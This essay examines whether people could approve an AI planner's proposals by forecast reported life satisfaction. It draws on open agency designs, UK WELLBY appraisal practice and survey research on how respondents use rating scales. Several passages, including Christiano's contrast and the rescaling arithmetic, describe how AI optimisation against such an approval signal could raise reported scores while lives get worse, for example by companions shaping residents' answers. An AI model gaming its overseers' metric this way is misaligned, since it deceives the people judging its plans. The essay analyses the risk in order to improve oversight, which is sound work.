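# Reported life satisfaction as an approval signal for AI-planned futures

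## Why an AI's plans might be judged by how satisfied people say they would be

Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their own life. Survey researchers measure it by asking people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives, usually from 0 to 10. Statistics offices publish the averages, economists study what affects them, and officials in the United Kingdom use them to put a value on public projects.

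The same number could help people decide whether to go ahead with a plan that an AI system has proposed. Some plans would change so much about people's lives that nobody could tell from reading them whether the result would be good. People might then ask the simpler question of how satisfied those living under the plan would say they were. A high forecast would count in the plan's favour and might even settle the matter. But getting from "people will report high satisfaction" to "this future is good" takes several inferences, each of which could fail.

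### Who proposes and who approves

The fallback only makes sense if somebody other than the AI system does the approving. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, describes such an arrangement, which he calls an open agency. He would divide up work that much writing on AI risk assigns to a single agent, which has a goal, plans for it and acts on the plan. In an open agency, generative models write a range of different plans, critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan as a set of bounded tasks with budgets and deadlines. People would discard most of the plans, and a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. One very capable model could fill several of these roles, since Drexler separates the roles without assuming that each system is weak.

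*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple (who writes as davidad), develops a more mathematical relative of this idea. It separates three kinds of work: modelling the world and finding out what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. AI services called elicitors would help people express their wishes in the model's formal language. Some elicitors would search for futures that satisfy every wish stated so far but that people would still strongly disapprove of. Before anything ran, stakeholders would get reports on the proposed policy and on where the world was heading without it, and they would decide by something like a weighted majority vote. A later research programme, Safeguarded AI, has superseded most of the draft, though Dalrymple still counts that programme as an open agency architecture.

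In both designs, the AI system that proposes the plans (the Planner) can be far more capable than the people who approve them, which creates problems. One reader of Drexler's proposal pointed out that even if people could read four billion proposals and pick the best, their choice would carry only 32 bits of information about what they want, while a serious plan runs to kilobytes at the very least. davidad adds that people's informal ways of evaluating outcomes are buggy and inconsistent, and that evaluating plans is harder still.

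His own remedy is a formal property that a plan must provably satisfy. It would limit some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as everyone keeping enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. But it would not help choose between two futures that both meet this minimum, which a satisfaction score seems able to do.

### A plan that nobody can picture

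Suppose the Planner proposes a thirty-year plan for a region of two million people. Machines take over nearly all paid work within ten years, and every household draws an income from what the machines produce. Each child grows up with an AI companion that teaches, gives medical advice, settles quarrels with the neighbours and arranges most friendships. A board of residents must approve or reject the plan.

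Engineers can check the power supply, accountants can check whether the incomes are affordable, and doctors can check the medical side, but the board can't check what it would be like to live there at forty, having never had a job or made a friend unaided. No community has lived like this. Unemployed people have some experience of life without work, but they live among people who have jobs, and they usually have less money. Retired people had careers first. The board's members could try to imagine the life, and some would find it appalling and others would envy it, but it's hard to see why either reaction should count for much.

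Suppose a forecasting model predicts that residents would rate their lives an average of 8.3 out of 10 under the plan and 7.4 without it. The board can understand that comparison quickly. The ratings also seem to come from the right people, because they represent the judgment of those who would live in the region.

### The approval rule

The rule can be put exactly. Write r_i(p) for the number that person i would report on the survey date if plan p went ahead, and n(p) for the number of people who would answer. The plan's score is the expected average answer:

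S(p) = E[ (r_1(p) + r_2(p) + … + r_n(p)) / n(p) ]

The approval rule is then to approve either the plan with the highest S(p) or any plan whose S(p) reaches a set level. If the highest score wins, a plan can be approved over another by a hundredth of a point, regardless of their other differences. With a set level, several plans may qualify, and the board can choose among them on other grounds.

Anyone using the rule would have to decide whose answers count and when to survey them, since answers in year five of a plan might be very different from those in year thirty. If plans change how many people there are, it also matters whether the board compares average or total scores. A plan that leaves one million people at 8 has a higher average than one that leaves two million at 7.5, but a much lower total.

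The score can come from a forecast made before the plan runs or from a survey taken after part of it has run. A forecast lets the board reject the plan while doing so is still easy, but the board has to trust a prediction about people in unprecedented circumstances. It also has to ask who made the prediction, because if the Planner did, the Planner is evaluating its own plan and the separation that Drexler and davidad wanted is lost. A survey gives the board residents' actual answers, but only for the people and years so far, so the board would still need a forecast for the remaining years. By the time of the survey, the plan may also be impossible to reverse, and it may have changed the residents themselves, including what they expect from life.

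No published proposal seems to recommend approving an AI system's plans based on how satisfied people say they would be, so the idea is best treated as an extrapolation from several existing ones. The Wellbeing Research Centre at Oxford comes close in its *Annual Report 26* (2026), which lists among the centre's research questions how to code for "optimising wellbeing in algorithms". That is an aim for the design of algorithms, and it doesn't specify who would approve what.

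### Why the measure appeals

The best argument for the rule is that people are authorities on their own lives. An outside evaluator sees a resident's income, health records and working hours, but the resident knows how these fit together, which of them matter to her, and what the records leave out. The economist Paul Frijters and his co-authors, including Richard Layard, build on this idea when they argue that governments should take wellbeing as their goal. They say citizens' evaluations of their own lives deserve weight because citizens are political agents. Layard has also long defended the more basic claim that we can explain why health or income matters by saying it makes people happier, but cannot point to anything further to explain why happiness matters.

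Layard's claim, however, is about happiness, and a person can judge her life a success while feeling miserable through most of it. Even if feeling good is valuable, it takes another argument to show that plans should be judged by reported life satisfaction, which records a judgement. The point about political agency supports this measure better because it gives weight to people's judgements directly. But it also seems to give residents a say over the plan itself, and they might want to reject a future in which they would be very satisfied.

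Life satisfaction also provides a common unit for comparing goods that usually lack one, such as a hospital and a park, or a shorter commute and a quieter street. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* explains that an average life satisfaction score can sum up a policy's broader effects on wellbeing. Researchers at the London School of Economics are developing cost-benefit methods on this basis. One of them, David Frayman, argues that government analysis currently counts only some of the non-monetary effects of policies, and that a more comprehensive approach would let governments spend more rationally.

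Another argument, which bears on the region in particular, is that people often mispredict what will make them happy. Officials at HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, give this as a reason to look at how satisfied people are after a change instead of asking them beforehand what they would pay for it. If that is right, the board's horror or envy is weak evidence about life under the plan, and the board would do better to find out what the inhabitants would report. The forecasting model would still have to predict those reports, and whether it would predict better than the board is an empirical question.

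### How the British government uses it

Governments already use life satisfaction to compare options, and the UK Treasury has put a monetary value on it. The unit is the WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year), a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one person for one year. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing (2020) describes adding up everyone's scores as the classical utilitarian approach, in which every person and every point on the scale counts equally.

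HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the low end follows the value that officials already gave to a year of healthy life, and the high end follows academic estimates of what people would pay for more satisfaction. If a policy raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the gain is worth 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per participant per year.

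Estimating the 0.2 is the hard part, and officials do it using data from people who have already been through something similar. Anglian Water, an English water company, wanted to know how much flooding harmed its customers. Its researchers matched answers from a national survey with records of floods and roadworks, and compared affected customers with unaffected ones. Sewage flooding inside the home was associated with a fall of about half a point (0.508) in life satisfaction, which the researchers assumed lasted six months.

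Nobody could do this for the region with the AI companions, because there are no records to match. HM Treasury's 2021 guidance marks the method as less suitable when the change has not already happened in some form. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, keeps the WELLBY and adds that wellbeing values rest on previous experiences, "not predictions". Officials do write an appraisal before a project starts, but they apply an effect already measured in a similar case. The approval rule would need forecasts for changes that have no similar case.

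HM Treasury tells officials that no single summary metric is enough to judge whether an option is value for money. They must also weigh risks, how costs and benefits are spread between groups, and benefits that nobody can price. They may use summary metrics only to compare options that serve the same objectives, but two of the Planner's futures might differ mainly in their objectives. The Office for National Statistics is similarly cautious and treats life satisfaction as one of seven headline measures of national wellbeing.

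The practice looks settled for now. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update its wellbeing guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, replied that the new Green Book reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing. She did not promise an update (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). The British precedent supports using life satisfaction as one input among several, for changes that resemble past ones, but it lends very little support to the rule.

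### Christiano's contrast

In a 2019 essay about how AI could go badly, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasted goals that are easy to measure with the harder goals that people actually care about. For example, he distinguished improving someone's reported life satisfaction from actually helping them live a good life.

Christiano explained the difference with a voter called Bob. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works, or build a good model of Bob and search it for actions that lead to the vote. If you want to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, trial and error won't work, because you can't quickly see whether you succeeded. You have to understand what you are doing and why it leads somewhere good. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap, since it lets people search through huge numbers of strategies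 for whatever raises a measured result. He also expected people to keep fixing the measures as they stopped matching the real goals, until the fixing became too complicated for human reasoning.

Discussing the essay with readers, Christiano considered an objective similar to the approval rule: choose actions that should lead to videos people would rate as acceptable. He thought this could well stop AI systems from killing people, but that the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because recognizing the problem would by then require understanding facts too complicated for humans. The satisfaction rule has a clear advantage over the videos because its raters live in the future they are rating. But they can also misunderstand their own situation, particularly if the plan installed the system that explains it to them.

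None of this is an experimental result, and Christiano thought people would more likely than not avoid the failure he described. One reader replied that more capable AI systems could also improve human reasoning, in which case the board might learn to judge the plan directly and need a survey number much less. Still, Christiano's pair of goals raises the right worry about the rule, which is that a search for high answers may find something other than good lives.

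### The seven assumptions

A high score certifies a future, in the sense of giving sufficient grounds for calling it good, only if all seven assumptions below hold. The score can still count as evidence if each assumption holds only imperfectly. Someone who is 90% confident in each assumption, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 48% confident that all seven hold (0.9 to the seventh power). The assumptions are surely not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but someone can be fairly confident in each assumption and still doubt that they all hold.

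1. The answer records a considered judgement. A resident who picks 8 has thought about her life as a whole, and is not passing on her mood that morning or being polite to the interviewer.

2. The same number means the same satisfaction, between neighbours and across the thirty years of the plan. WELLBY calculations need something close to this already. HM Treasury notes that studies typically assume that the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change is worth the same to everybody.

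3. Satisfaction moves with how lives go. If people drift back to their old level after lasting gains and losses, then a good plan and a mediocre one could end up with much the same score.

4. Someone can forecast the answers, including those of people whose upbringing, work and friendships have no precedent. A survey taken partway through removes this need only for the part that has already run.

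5. The link between high answers and good lives survives the selection of plans. The link might hold across the lives people lead today and fail among plans picked for their scores, which is the pattern that Goodhart's law describes.

6. Satisfaction means a life that is good for the person. Philosophers have usually recognised three accounts of what makes a life go well: pleasure, getting what one wants, and a list of goods that count whether or not one wants them. Plant (2023), in *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?*, discusses a rival on which life satisfaction itself is wellbeing, and observes that it is especially prominent outside philosophy. Someone who holds one of the older accounts can still use the number as an indicator, but then owes an explanation of why it would go on indicating the right thing in a very strange future.

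7. The survey covers all that matters. HM Treasury accepts wellbeing as the only outcome in a cost-effectiveness comparison when it captures everything the proposal affects, and rejects it when there are material benefits beyond wellbeing. The UK survey behind many of the Treasury's figures also leaves out adults in care homes and prisons. A plan for the region would affect people outside it, animals, and children too young to answer, and none of them would appear in the 8.3.

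## What the surveys ask and what people consult when they answer

The region's forecast of 8.3 predicts answers to one particular survey question, and the board would need to know which one. In some surveys people judge their life as a whole, and in others they record how they felt during particular parts of a day. The board would also need to know what people think about when they answer, since someone who gives a number in two seconds may not have made a considered judgement.

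### Asking for a verdict on life

The psychologist Hadley Cantril devised one of the best-known questions in the 1960s. A respondent imagines a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for her, to 10, the best possible life for her. Her score is the step she says she stands on now. Gallup asks people in most countries this question, known as the Cantril ladder.

National statistics offices tend to use a plainer question. The OECD's guidelines for these offices word it as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" (*Core and extended survey modules*, 2025). People answer from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). Close to 90% of OECD member states collect life satisfaction data, according to the guidelines' *Executive summary*.

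The same person can answer the two questions differently. A resident convinced that no better life is open to her could honestly place herself on the top step of the ladder and still be only fairly satisfied.

In 1985, Ed Diener and his colleagues introduced the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which has five statements instead of one question. People say how far they agree that their life is close to their ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with it, that they have got the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they could live it again. The last two statements cover a person's whole life so far, so a resident who was fifty when the plan began would partly be rating the years before it. Each answer runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 5 to 35, with 20 as the midpoint. Swami, Stieger and colleagues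 (2025), in *Life satisfaction around the world*, studied the scale in 40 languages across 65 nations.

The OECD tells statistics offices to keep to the exact wording of the single life satisfaction question, ask it near the start of the survey, and avoid putting it straight after questions on health or household finances, which might influence the answer. The question's phrase "these days" is deliberately loose because the OECD wants people to assess their lives rather than report their current mood. An office with room for only one wellbeing question should choose this one. With a little more room, it should also ask how worthwhile people find the things they do and how much pain they have felt over the past week.

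The OECD also wants offices to publish, along with the average, how widely the answers spread and what share of people answer 4 or below. The approval rule uses only the average, so it would treat two regions that average 8.3 the same, even if everyone in one answers 8 or 9 while in the other 83% of people answer 10 and 17% answer 0.

### Asking about yesterday

Experience sampling is the most direct way to find out how people feel at particular moments (their experienced affect). Participants carry a handheld computer that prompts them several times a day to record immediately where they are, what they are doing, who they are with and how they feel. They don't have to remember anything, but the method is expensive, participants find it tiresome, and it rarely catches brief or uncommon events.

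In *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (2004), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and four co-authors introduced a cheaper substitute, the day reconstruction method. They tried it on 1,018 employed women in Texas and focused on the 909 who had worked on the day they were asked about.

Each woman first answered some general questions, including one about her satisfaction with life. She then wrote a diary of the previous day, which she could keep private. The diary was meant to bring back specific memories before she answered questions about her feelings. She divided the day into episodes, gave each one a short name such as "at lunch with B", and noted when it began and ended. The women listed 14 episodes on average, each lasting about an hour. Each woman then went through her episodes one by one, recording what she was doing, where and with whom, and rating twelve feelings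 from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The whole questionnaire took 45 to 75 minutes.

The researchers scored each episode by its net affect, the average rating of the positive feelings minus the average rating of the negative ones. They scored a day by averaging the net affect of its episodes, weighted by how long each lasted. If a woman has a net affect of 1 for two hours and 4 for one hour, her weighted average is (2 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 3 = 2, whereas the unweighted average would be 2.5.

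People don't seem to do this weighting themselves when they look back on an experience. *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) describes a 1993 experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water and rated the pain from 0 to 14 as it went on. Their average rating rose from 4.0 after ten seconds to 8.4 after a minute, then fell to about 6.5 as the experimenters warmed the water by one degree. When people later judged such episodes as a whole, the worst moment and the end strongly affected their judgements, but the length of the episode had no effect.

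Episode ratings can also contradict people's general opinions about their lives. When earlier surveys asked how much people enjoyed various activities, time with their children ranked highest. In the Texas diaries, looking after children ranked near the bottom, just above working, housework and commuting. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that a general question makes people think of a typical picture of family life and discourages them from admitting to feelings they think they shouldn't have.

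The main evidence that the women remembered their feelings accurately is their reported tiredness, which fell until about noon and then rose, closely matching the pattern in an earlier experience sampling study. Most people would expect tiredness to build steadily through the day, so the women were probably not just guessing. But the earlier study had different participants, so the match is evidence that the women's reports were accurate on average, not that each woman remembered her own day correctly.

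The OECD now recommends a much shorter version for national surveys. People who are already filling in a diary of how they spend their time rate each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant), which adds about five minutes.

### Counting unpleasant time

Kahneman and Krueger proposed a way of scoring such diaries that depends less on how each person uses the scale. They class an episode as unpleasant if the person's highest rating for any negative feeling is above her highest rating for any positive feeling. The U-index (for "unpleasant" or "undesirable") is then the share of time that she spends in unpleasant episodes:

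U = (time in episodes where the strongest feeling is negative) / (time in all episodes)

If a woman rates her commute 4 for frustration and no higher than 3 for any positive feeling, the commute counts as unpleasant. A more reserved woman with the same feelings might write 2 and 1, but her commute would also count as unpleasant, because only the order of the ratings matters. Stretching or compressing the scale in other ways doesn't change the result either, provided that a person does so in the same way for positive and negative feelings.

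However, the U-index leaves out intensity. It counts an hour of mild worry with no stronger positive feeling the same as an hour of terror, and an hour of joy the same as an hour that was just about all right.

On average, the Texas women spent 17.7% of their time in an unpleasant state. The figure was about 29% for the morning commute, 21% for work and 7% for socialising after work. A tenth of the women accounted for 38% of all the unpleasant time. If the Planner's region looked like this, the board might learn more from finding out who was in that tenth than from the average.

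### When the measures disagree

Suppose the board has to choose between two plans and has forecasts of both measures.

| | Average step on the ladder | Unpleasant hours out of 16 waking hours | U-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 8 | 5 | 31% |
| Plan B | 6 | 2 | 12.5% |

Plan A wins by two steps if the board goes by the ladder, but plan B wins by three hours a day per resident if it goes by the U-index. Under plan A, residents might have difficult projects and often be frustrated, but be proud of what they have done. Under plan B, they might have easy days and good company, while many think their lives have amounted to less than they should have.

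In the Texas data, the two kinds of measure usually agree. Women who were very satisfied with their lives spent 11% of their time in an unpleasant state, compared with 49% for women who were not at all satisfied. But the correlation between life satisfaction and net affect was only 0.38, so each accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. Married women were slightly more satisfied with their lives than divorced women but felt slightly worse over the day.

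An approver who picks plan A accepts the residents' judgment of their lives, including the hours they dislike. This fits the argument that people are authorities on their own lives. But it assumes that the residents took those hours into account, and the cold-water experiment gives some reason to doubt that people keep track of how long bad experiences last.

An approver who picks plan B puts feelings ahead of the residents' verdict. She also has to treat an unpleasant hour as equally bad whatever it was for, so an hour struggling with a proof counts the same as an hour in a traffic jam. Many people would reject that view of their own lives, and I think they'd have a point, at least if they chose the struggle.

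An approver who wants to use both measures needs an exchange rate between them. If each unpleasant hour per day lowers a plan's score by k steps of the ladder, plan A scores 8 − 5k and plan B scores 6 − 2k. Plan A scores higher if k is below two-thirds, and plan B if it is above. Neither the ladder nor the diary can be used to determine k. The board would have to choose it or ask people what trade they would accept, which would require another survey with its own problems.

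### How people arrive at a number

Kahneman and Krueger describe life satisfaction as a judgement that people mostly form only when asked, and that depends partly on their mood, their memory and the immediate context. People find such questions easy enough to answer. In a 1998 American survey, fewer than 1% of respondents refused a question about their happiness or said they didn't know, while 17% refused to give their earnings.

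The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack argued that people answer questions about their life satisfaction using whatever is on their minds at the time. In a 1987 experiment by Schwarz, people photocopied a sheet of paper before filling in a questionnaire about their lives. A randomly chosen half found a dime on the copier and reported substantially higher life satisfaction than the others. Schwarz and Gerald Clore also found that people reported more satisfaction when the weather was nice, but not if the researchers had first asked them about the weather. Presumably the question led people to attribute their good mood to the weather, so they didn't take it as a sign that their lives were going well.

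If finding a dime reliably changed how people rated their whole lives, it would be hard to call the ratings considered judgements. But the weather result, at least, looks doubtful, because Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless later failed to find the expected effect in a far larger study.

Question order may be a bigger problem. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone found in Gallup data that people rated their lives lower on average after questions about politics. *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales from Long Cognitive Interviews* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as a sign that different issues come to mind at different times. Kahneman and Krueger expect the effects of irrelevant recent events, such as finding a coin or missing a bus, to average out in a representative sample. But the effect of a politics question won't average out if everyone hears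 it before rating their life.

The board could control for question order by fixing the questionnaire in advance and using it for both forecasts. Any shift in the answers would then cancel out, as long as it was the same size with and without the plan. The board would have more trouble with influences that are part of the plan. If the AI companions remind residents every morning how much they have to be grateful for, the reminders could affect answers the way an earlier survey question does, and only people living under the plan would hear them.

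### What people say they were thinking about

Researchers can also ask people to explain their numbers. For the preprint *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, Fabian and colleagues interviewed about 100 residents of the United Kingdom for 30 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers began with either the ladder or a life satisfaction question, chosen at random. They then asked what the person had been thinking about, what kind of life would have led them to give a different number, and what 0 and 10 would mean. The researchers sought a varied group but recruited through acquaintances, students and social media, so their percentages describe these interviewees, not the country.

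Much of the interview evidence supports the surveys. Most people gave coherent reasons for their answers, and those with better lives generally gave higher numbers. Few thought their emotions or recent events had affected their answer. Some had a close relative in hospital less than a week before the interview and still said their answer was based on a longer view.

This doesn't quite refute Schwarz and Strack, because people can be wrong about what influenced them. In the weather study, the effect appeared only when nobody had drawn attention to the weather. While explaining his number, one interviewee realised that he had left out his health, which he thought he had probably been taking for granted. Fabian and colleagues saw some signs that people were making up reasons after they had answered. Some interviewees seemed to answer by checking how they felt, while others went through their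 pay, housing and hobbies and took off points for what was missing.

People also differed in what period they had in mind. About 38% were thinking of life right now, 17% of the past few years and 12% of their whole lives, with the rest spread over periods from a few days to a few decades. Older people were especially likely to think of their whole lives, and some of them said they would give a lower number for the present alone, because their health was failing or their friends were dying. In a survey in year five of the region's plan, a seventy-year-old who rates her whole life is mostly rating the years before the machines took over the work, so her high score is weak evidence about the plan.

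Most interviewees considered only their own circumstances. Some included a partner or close family, but nobody went further. A plan could therefore make life worse for strangers without much affecting the answers of people who were doing well, even if those people would have objected to it if asked.

Many interviewees also refused to go above 8. Some thought that life could always be better, and one wouldn't give her life a 10 even though she couldn't name anything that would improve it. The interviewers thought that people who answered 10 were no more satisfied than many who answered 8, and just scored more generously. Average life satisfaction in the UK was already about 7.5 in the year to March 2019, so there may be little room for it to rise. The forecast of 8.3 for the region would then be either a remarkable achievement or a sign that residents had started using the scale differently.

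At least one interviewee clearly did that. A woman with severe long COVID rated her life 7 and said she would have given it about the same rating in 2019, when she was running half marathons. Yet she was clear that her life had become much less satisfying.

People didn't mind giving a number at the start of the interview, but many disliked having their lives analysed on the basis of it, and some called the exercise limiting or meaningless. Fabian and colleagues take this as evidence against calling life satisfaction surveys democratic. They argue that if people could tell policymakers directly how their lives were going, they wouldn't choose to do it with a single number. The objection seems fair, and it weakens the idea that the approval rule gives residents a voice, but a number that people dislike giving could still be accurate.

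### Evidence that the answers carry information

One basic check of whether the answers are stable is to ask the same people again. Kahneman and Krueger compared the answers of 218 Texas women who rated their life satisfaction on a four-option question twice, two weeks apart. The correlation was 0.59. An earlier study that used a five-item measure found a correlation of 0.77 over four weeks, which suggests that asking several questions averages out some of the chance influences on each answer. When people are interviewed again about their education or earnings, the correlation is typically about 0.90.

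If the women's real satisfaction hardly changed in two weeks, a correlation of 0.59 means that passing influences and errors produced about 40% of the variation between their answers. That would be a serious problem when judging one woman's life from one answer, but it matters much less for an average. In a survey of 10,000 people whose answers typically differ from the average by about two points, influences that vary independently from person to person would usually shift the average by only about a hundredth of a point. The gap between 8.3 and 7.4 in the region is far larger. However, a board that always approved the plan with the highest score might sometimes be choosing based on noise.

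Stable answers may reflect people's temperament rather than how their lives are going. *Life satisfaction and domain satisfaction*, a meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time, found that people largely keep their place in the ranking from most to least satisfied, which supports treating life satisfaction as something like a personality trait. Kahneman and Krueger report that temperament typically explains much more of the variation between people than their circumstances do. This would be a problem if the board compared the region with another region, but it is less of a problem when the board compares the same residents with and without a plan, since a cheerful person is likely to be cheerful either way.

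Reported life satisfaction also correlates with physical outcomes that people can't easily talk themselves into. When researchers exposed volunteers to a cold virus, those who had reported higher life satisfaction were less likely to fall ill and recovered faster if they did. In another study, more satisfied people healed faster from a small wound. Good health might explain both the satisfaction and the recovery, but these patterns would be surprising if people were picking numbers at random.

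The most extensive evidence links people's ratings to what they do next. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) uses about 700,000 observations of tens of thousands of people. The data cover 34 years in Germany, 25 in the UK and 20 in Australia, according to Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*. People who gave lower scores were more likely to later move out of their neighbourhood, separate from their partner, quit their job or go to hospital. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive of Their Behavior* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had only a 10% probability of quitting.

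Kaiser and Oswald found that the relationship was close to a straight line, so each point lower on the scale went with a roughly equal rise in the chance of leaving. In the interviews, which Kaiser also worked on, few people described the steps on their own scale as equal. Both findings could be right despite the apparent conflict, since a straight line between numbers and actions doesn't show how much satisfaction changes with each step.

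These results make it very hard to dismiss the numbers as meaningless, but they support the approval rule less than they might seem to. Much of the evidence concerns satisfaction with one part of life, such as a job or a marriage, while the rule uses satisfaction with life as a whole. Some evidence does cover life as a whole, such as a 2001 study, described in Scientific American, in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the following 20 years. Kaiser has said that nobody knows whether the findings would hold in low- and middle-income countries, let alone in a place like the region.

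The people in these studies could also show their dissatisfaction by quitting a job or moving out of a neighbourhood, so researchers could compare what they said with what they did. In the region, few people would have jobs, and the AI companions would settle many of the quarrels that might otherwise make someone move. Fewer departures might mean that residents were content, or only that they had fewer jobs to quit and fewer quarrels to move away from, so the board would find it harder to check their answers against their behaviour.

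## How a judgement becomes a number and how the scale shifts

A resident who has thought carefully about her life still has to turn her judgement into a number. An equally satisfied neighbour might pick a different number, and so might she in ten years, even if her satisfaction hasn't changed. The woman with severe long COVID who still rated her life 7 shows how much a rating can leave out. The board therefore needs to know whether the plan would make residents more satisfied or only change how they use the scale.

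### The reporting function

The satisfaction that a person has is her latent satisfaction, since nobody else can observe it. The economist Andrew Oswald called the rule by which she turns it into an answer her reporting function:

r = f(s)

A person with latent satisfaction s reports a number r = f(s), where f is her rule for turning satisfaction into a number. This rule may differ between people and change over time. Researchers see only r, so to learn anything about s they have to assume something about f, and they usually assume that everybody has the same one.

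Mark Fabian, one of the researchers who interviewed UK residents about their answers, compares respondents to teachers marking essays. Two teachers can agree on how good each essay is, yet one marks more generously than the other. In his model, which builds on work by the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Didier Blanchet, a respondent has to decide what period and which people to consider, then rank her life among the other lives she might have had. She then has to fit that ranking onto a few numbers, which means deciding whether a 10 is the best life any human being has had or the best one realistically open to her.

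She could do any of this differently next time. If the interviewer calls at the end of the financial year, she may think mostly about her business, and at Christmas she may think about her family. Age can change the scale more slowly. When Peter Ubel and his colleagues asked people to rate their health against "perfect health" without saying whose, people seemed to have in mind something between perfect health at 20 and perfect health at their own age. So a health rating of 8 probably means something different to a person at 80 than it did at 40.

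### Migrants from Tonga

New Zealand gives visas by lottery to people from Tonga, and about 10% of applicants win. Because the draw is random, the losers show roughly how the winners would have lived if they had stayed. The economist Steven Stillman and his colleagues surveyed both groups two to five years later, asking people to place themselves on a ten-step ladder with the poorest at the bottom and the rich at the top.

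The migrants had higher real incomes on average than the applicants who had lost and stayed in Tonga, but they placed themselves no higher on the ladder. Yet they seemed to think they had moved up. When Stillman's team asked them which step they had been on in Tonga, they chose one that was, on average, 0.75 steps below their current one.

This ladder measured wealth, so the researchers could check the answers against incomes, but satisfaction has no outside check. Fabian asks us to imagine the same pattern in a life satisfaction survey, with a migrant who becomes more satisfied but keeps reporting the same number because she has also discovered ways of living well that she hadn't known about. If someone asked her directly whether she was more satisfied than she had been in Tonga, she would say yes.

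Memory might explain part of the result. The psychologist Michael Ross put students through a study skills course that didn't improve their skills. Afterwards they rated their skills about as they had before, but they remembered having been worse at the start, apparently because they assumed the course must have helped. The migrants may likewise have assumed that moving to a richer country had raised their position. That would explain why they remembered a lower step, but not why, with higher incomes, they placed themselves no higher than those who had stayed.

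### Three reasons for a steady answer

Someone's answer can stay the same, or return to its old level, for quite different reasons, and Fabian separates three of them.

In scale norming, the reporting function changes while latent satisfaction doesn't. A person whose satisfaction hasn't changed might report a 4 in one survey and a 6 in the next only because she marks more generously.

In adaptation, a person's satisfaction itself changes. In Fabian's example, a man burns his forearm and his satisfaction drops from 7 to 3, then climbs back to 7 over the next two years as he gets used to the scar. His answers are accurate throughout, and by the end he is as satisfied as he was before the burn.

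In a reference point shift, a person starts judging her life by a new standard, and the new standard also changes how she feels. During a lockdown, for example, she might stop comparing her days with the ones she used to spend at the gym and remind herself instead that she isn't ill. She then rates her life more generously, and doing so makes her feel better.

These differences matter a great deal to the board. If the AI companions' daily reminders about gratitude make residents feel better, some of the rise in the score is a real benefit. If the reminders only teach residents to say higher numbers, none of it is. But the answers alone can't settle which has happened. People with spinal injuries sometimes report the same number three years after the injury as they did before it, and all three explanations fit. (Researchers do have evidence of real adaptation, but they need more than one series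 of numbers to establish it.)

### How a fall can look like a rise

Suppose a resident rates her life by comparing it with the best life she can imagine. If b is how satisfying that best life would be, her answer is

r = 10 × s / b

At first her satisfaction is 6 and the best life she can imagine, b, is worth 10, so she reports a 6. Over the next five years her satisfaction rises by a quarter, to 7.5. She also meets people whose lives go better than she had thought possible, and b rises to 12.5. She still reports a 6, because 10 × 7.5 / 12.5 = 6.

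People near the top of the scale have a particular reason to rescale. Someone who reports an 8 and expects her life to keep improving will soon run out of numbers, so she may let each number stand for more. Fabian suggests this as one reason why rich countries struggle to raise their averages above 8. Rescaling is also one of several explanations for why averages stay flat as incomes grow.

The same arithmetic can also raise reported satisfaction when actual satisfaction falls. Suppose that without the plan, the average resident's satisfaction is 7.4 and the best life she can imagine is worth 10, so she reports 7.4. Under the plan, her satisfaction is only 6.64, but the best life she can imagine is worth 8, so she reports 10 × 6.64 / 8 = 8.3. This happens even though the forecast was exactly right and every resident answered honestly.

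The AI companions could narrow what people imagine without anyone intending it, simply by seldom mentioning other ways to live. The approval rule would also penalise a plan that broadened what people imagine. If better schools and more travel raised satisfaction from 7.4 to 7.9 and b from 10 to 11, residents would report about 7.2, and the board would reject the plan even though it had made them more satisfied.

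The formula is only an illustration, and real people probably don't divide one number by another. How much their scales move, and in which direction, is an empirical question.

### What people remember about their old answers

Fabian tried to detect changes in how people use the scale by asking them about the same ten years in two ways. About 280 master's students and 1,050 Australians each drew a line showing how their life satisfaction had changed over the past decade. They also rated their lives now, from 1 to 10, and gave the rating they would have given ten years earlier. If someone had used the scale consistently, her line should roughly match the change between her two ratings.

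Most people's lines and ratings were consistent enough, but some differed widely. One person drew a rise of nine points but gave the same rating for both dates. Another drew a rise of 4.5 points but rated today four points lower than ten years before. The answers of 13.6% of respondents fitted scale norming on a fairly broad definition, which includes everyone whose line and ratings went in opposite directions.

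Poor memory is unlikely to explain the mismatches, since it should distort the line and the old rating alike. But careless answers could explain some of them, and a person's life might have to improve enormously before she would raise her rating by one point. The 13.6% is therefore best treated as a sign that scale norming happens, not as an estimate of how common it is.

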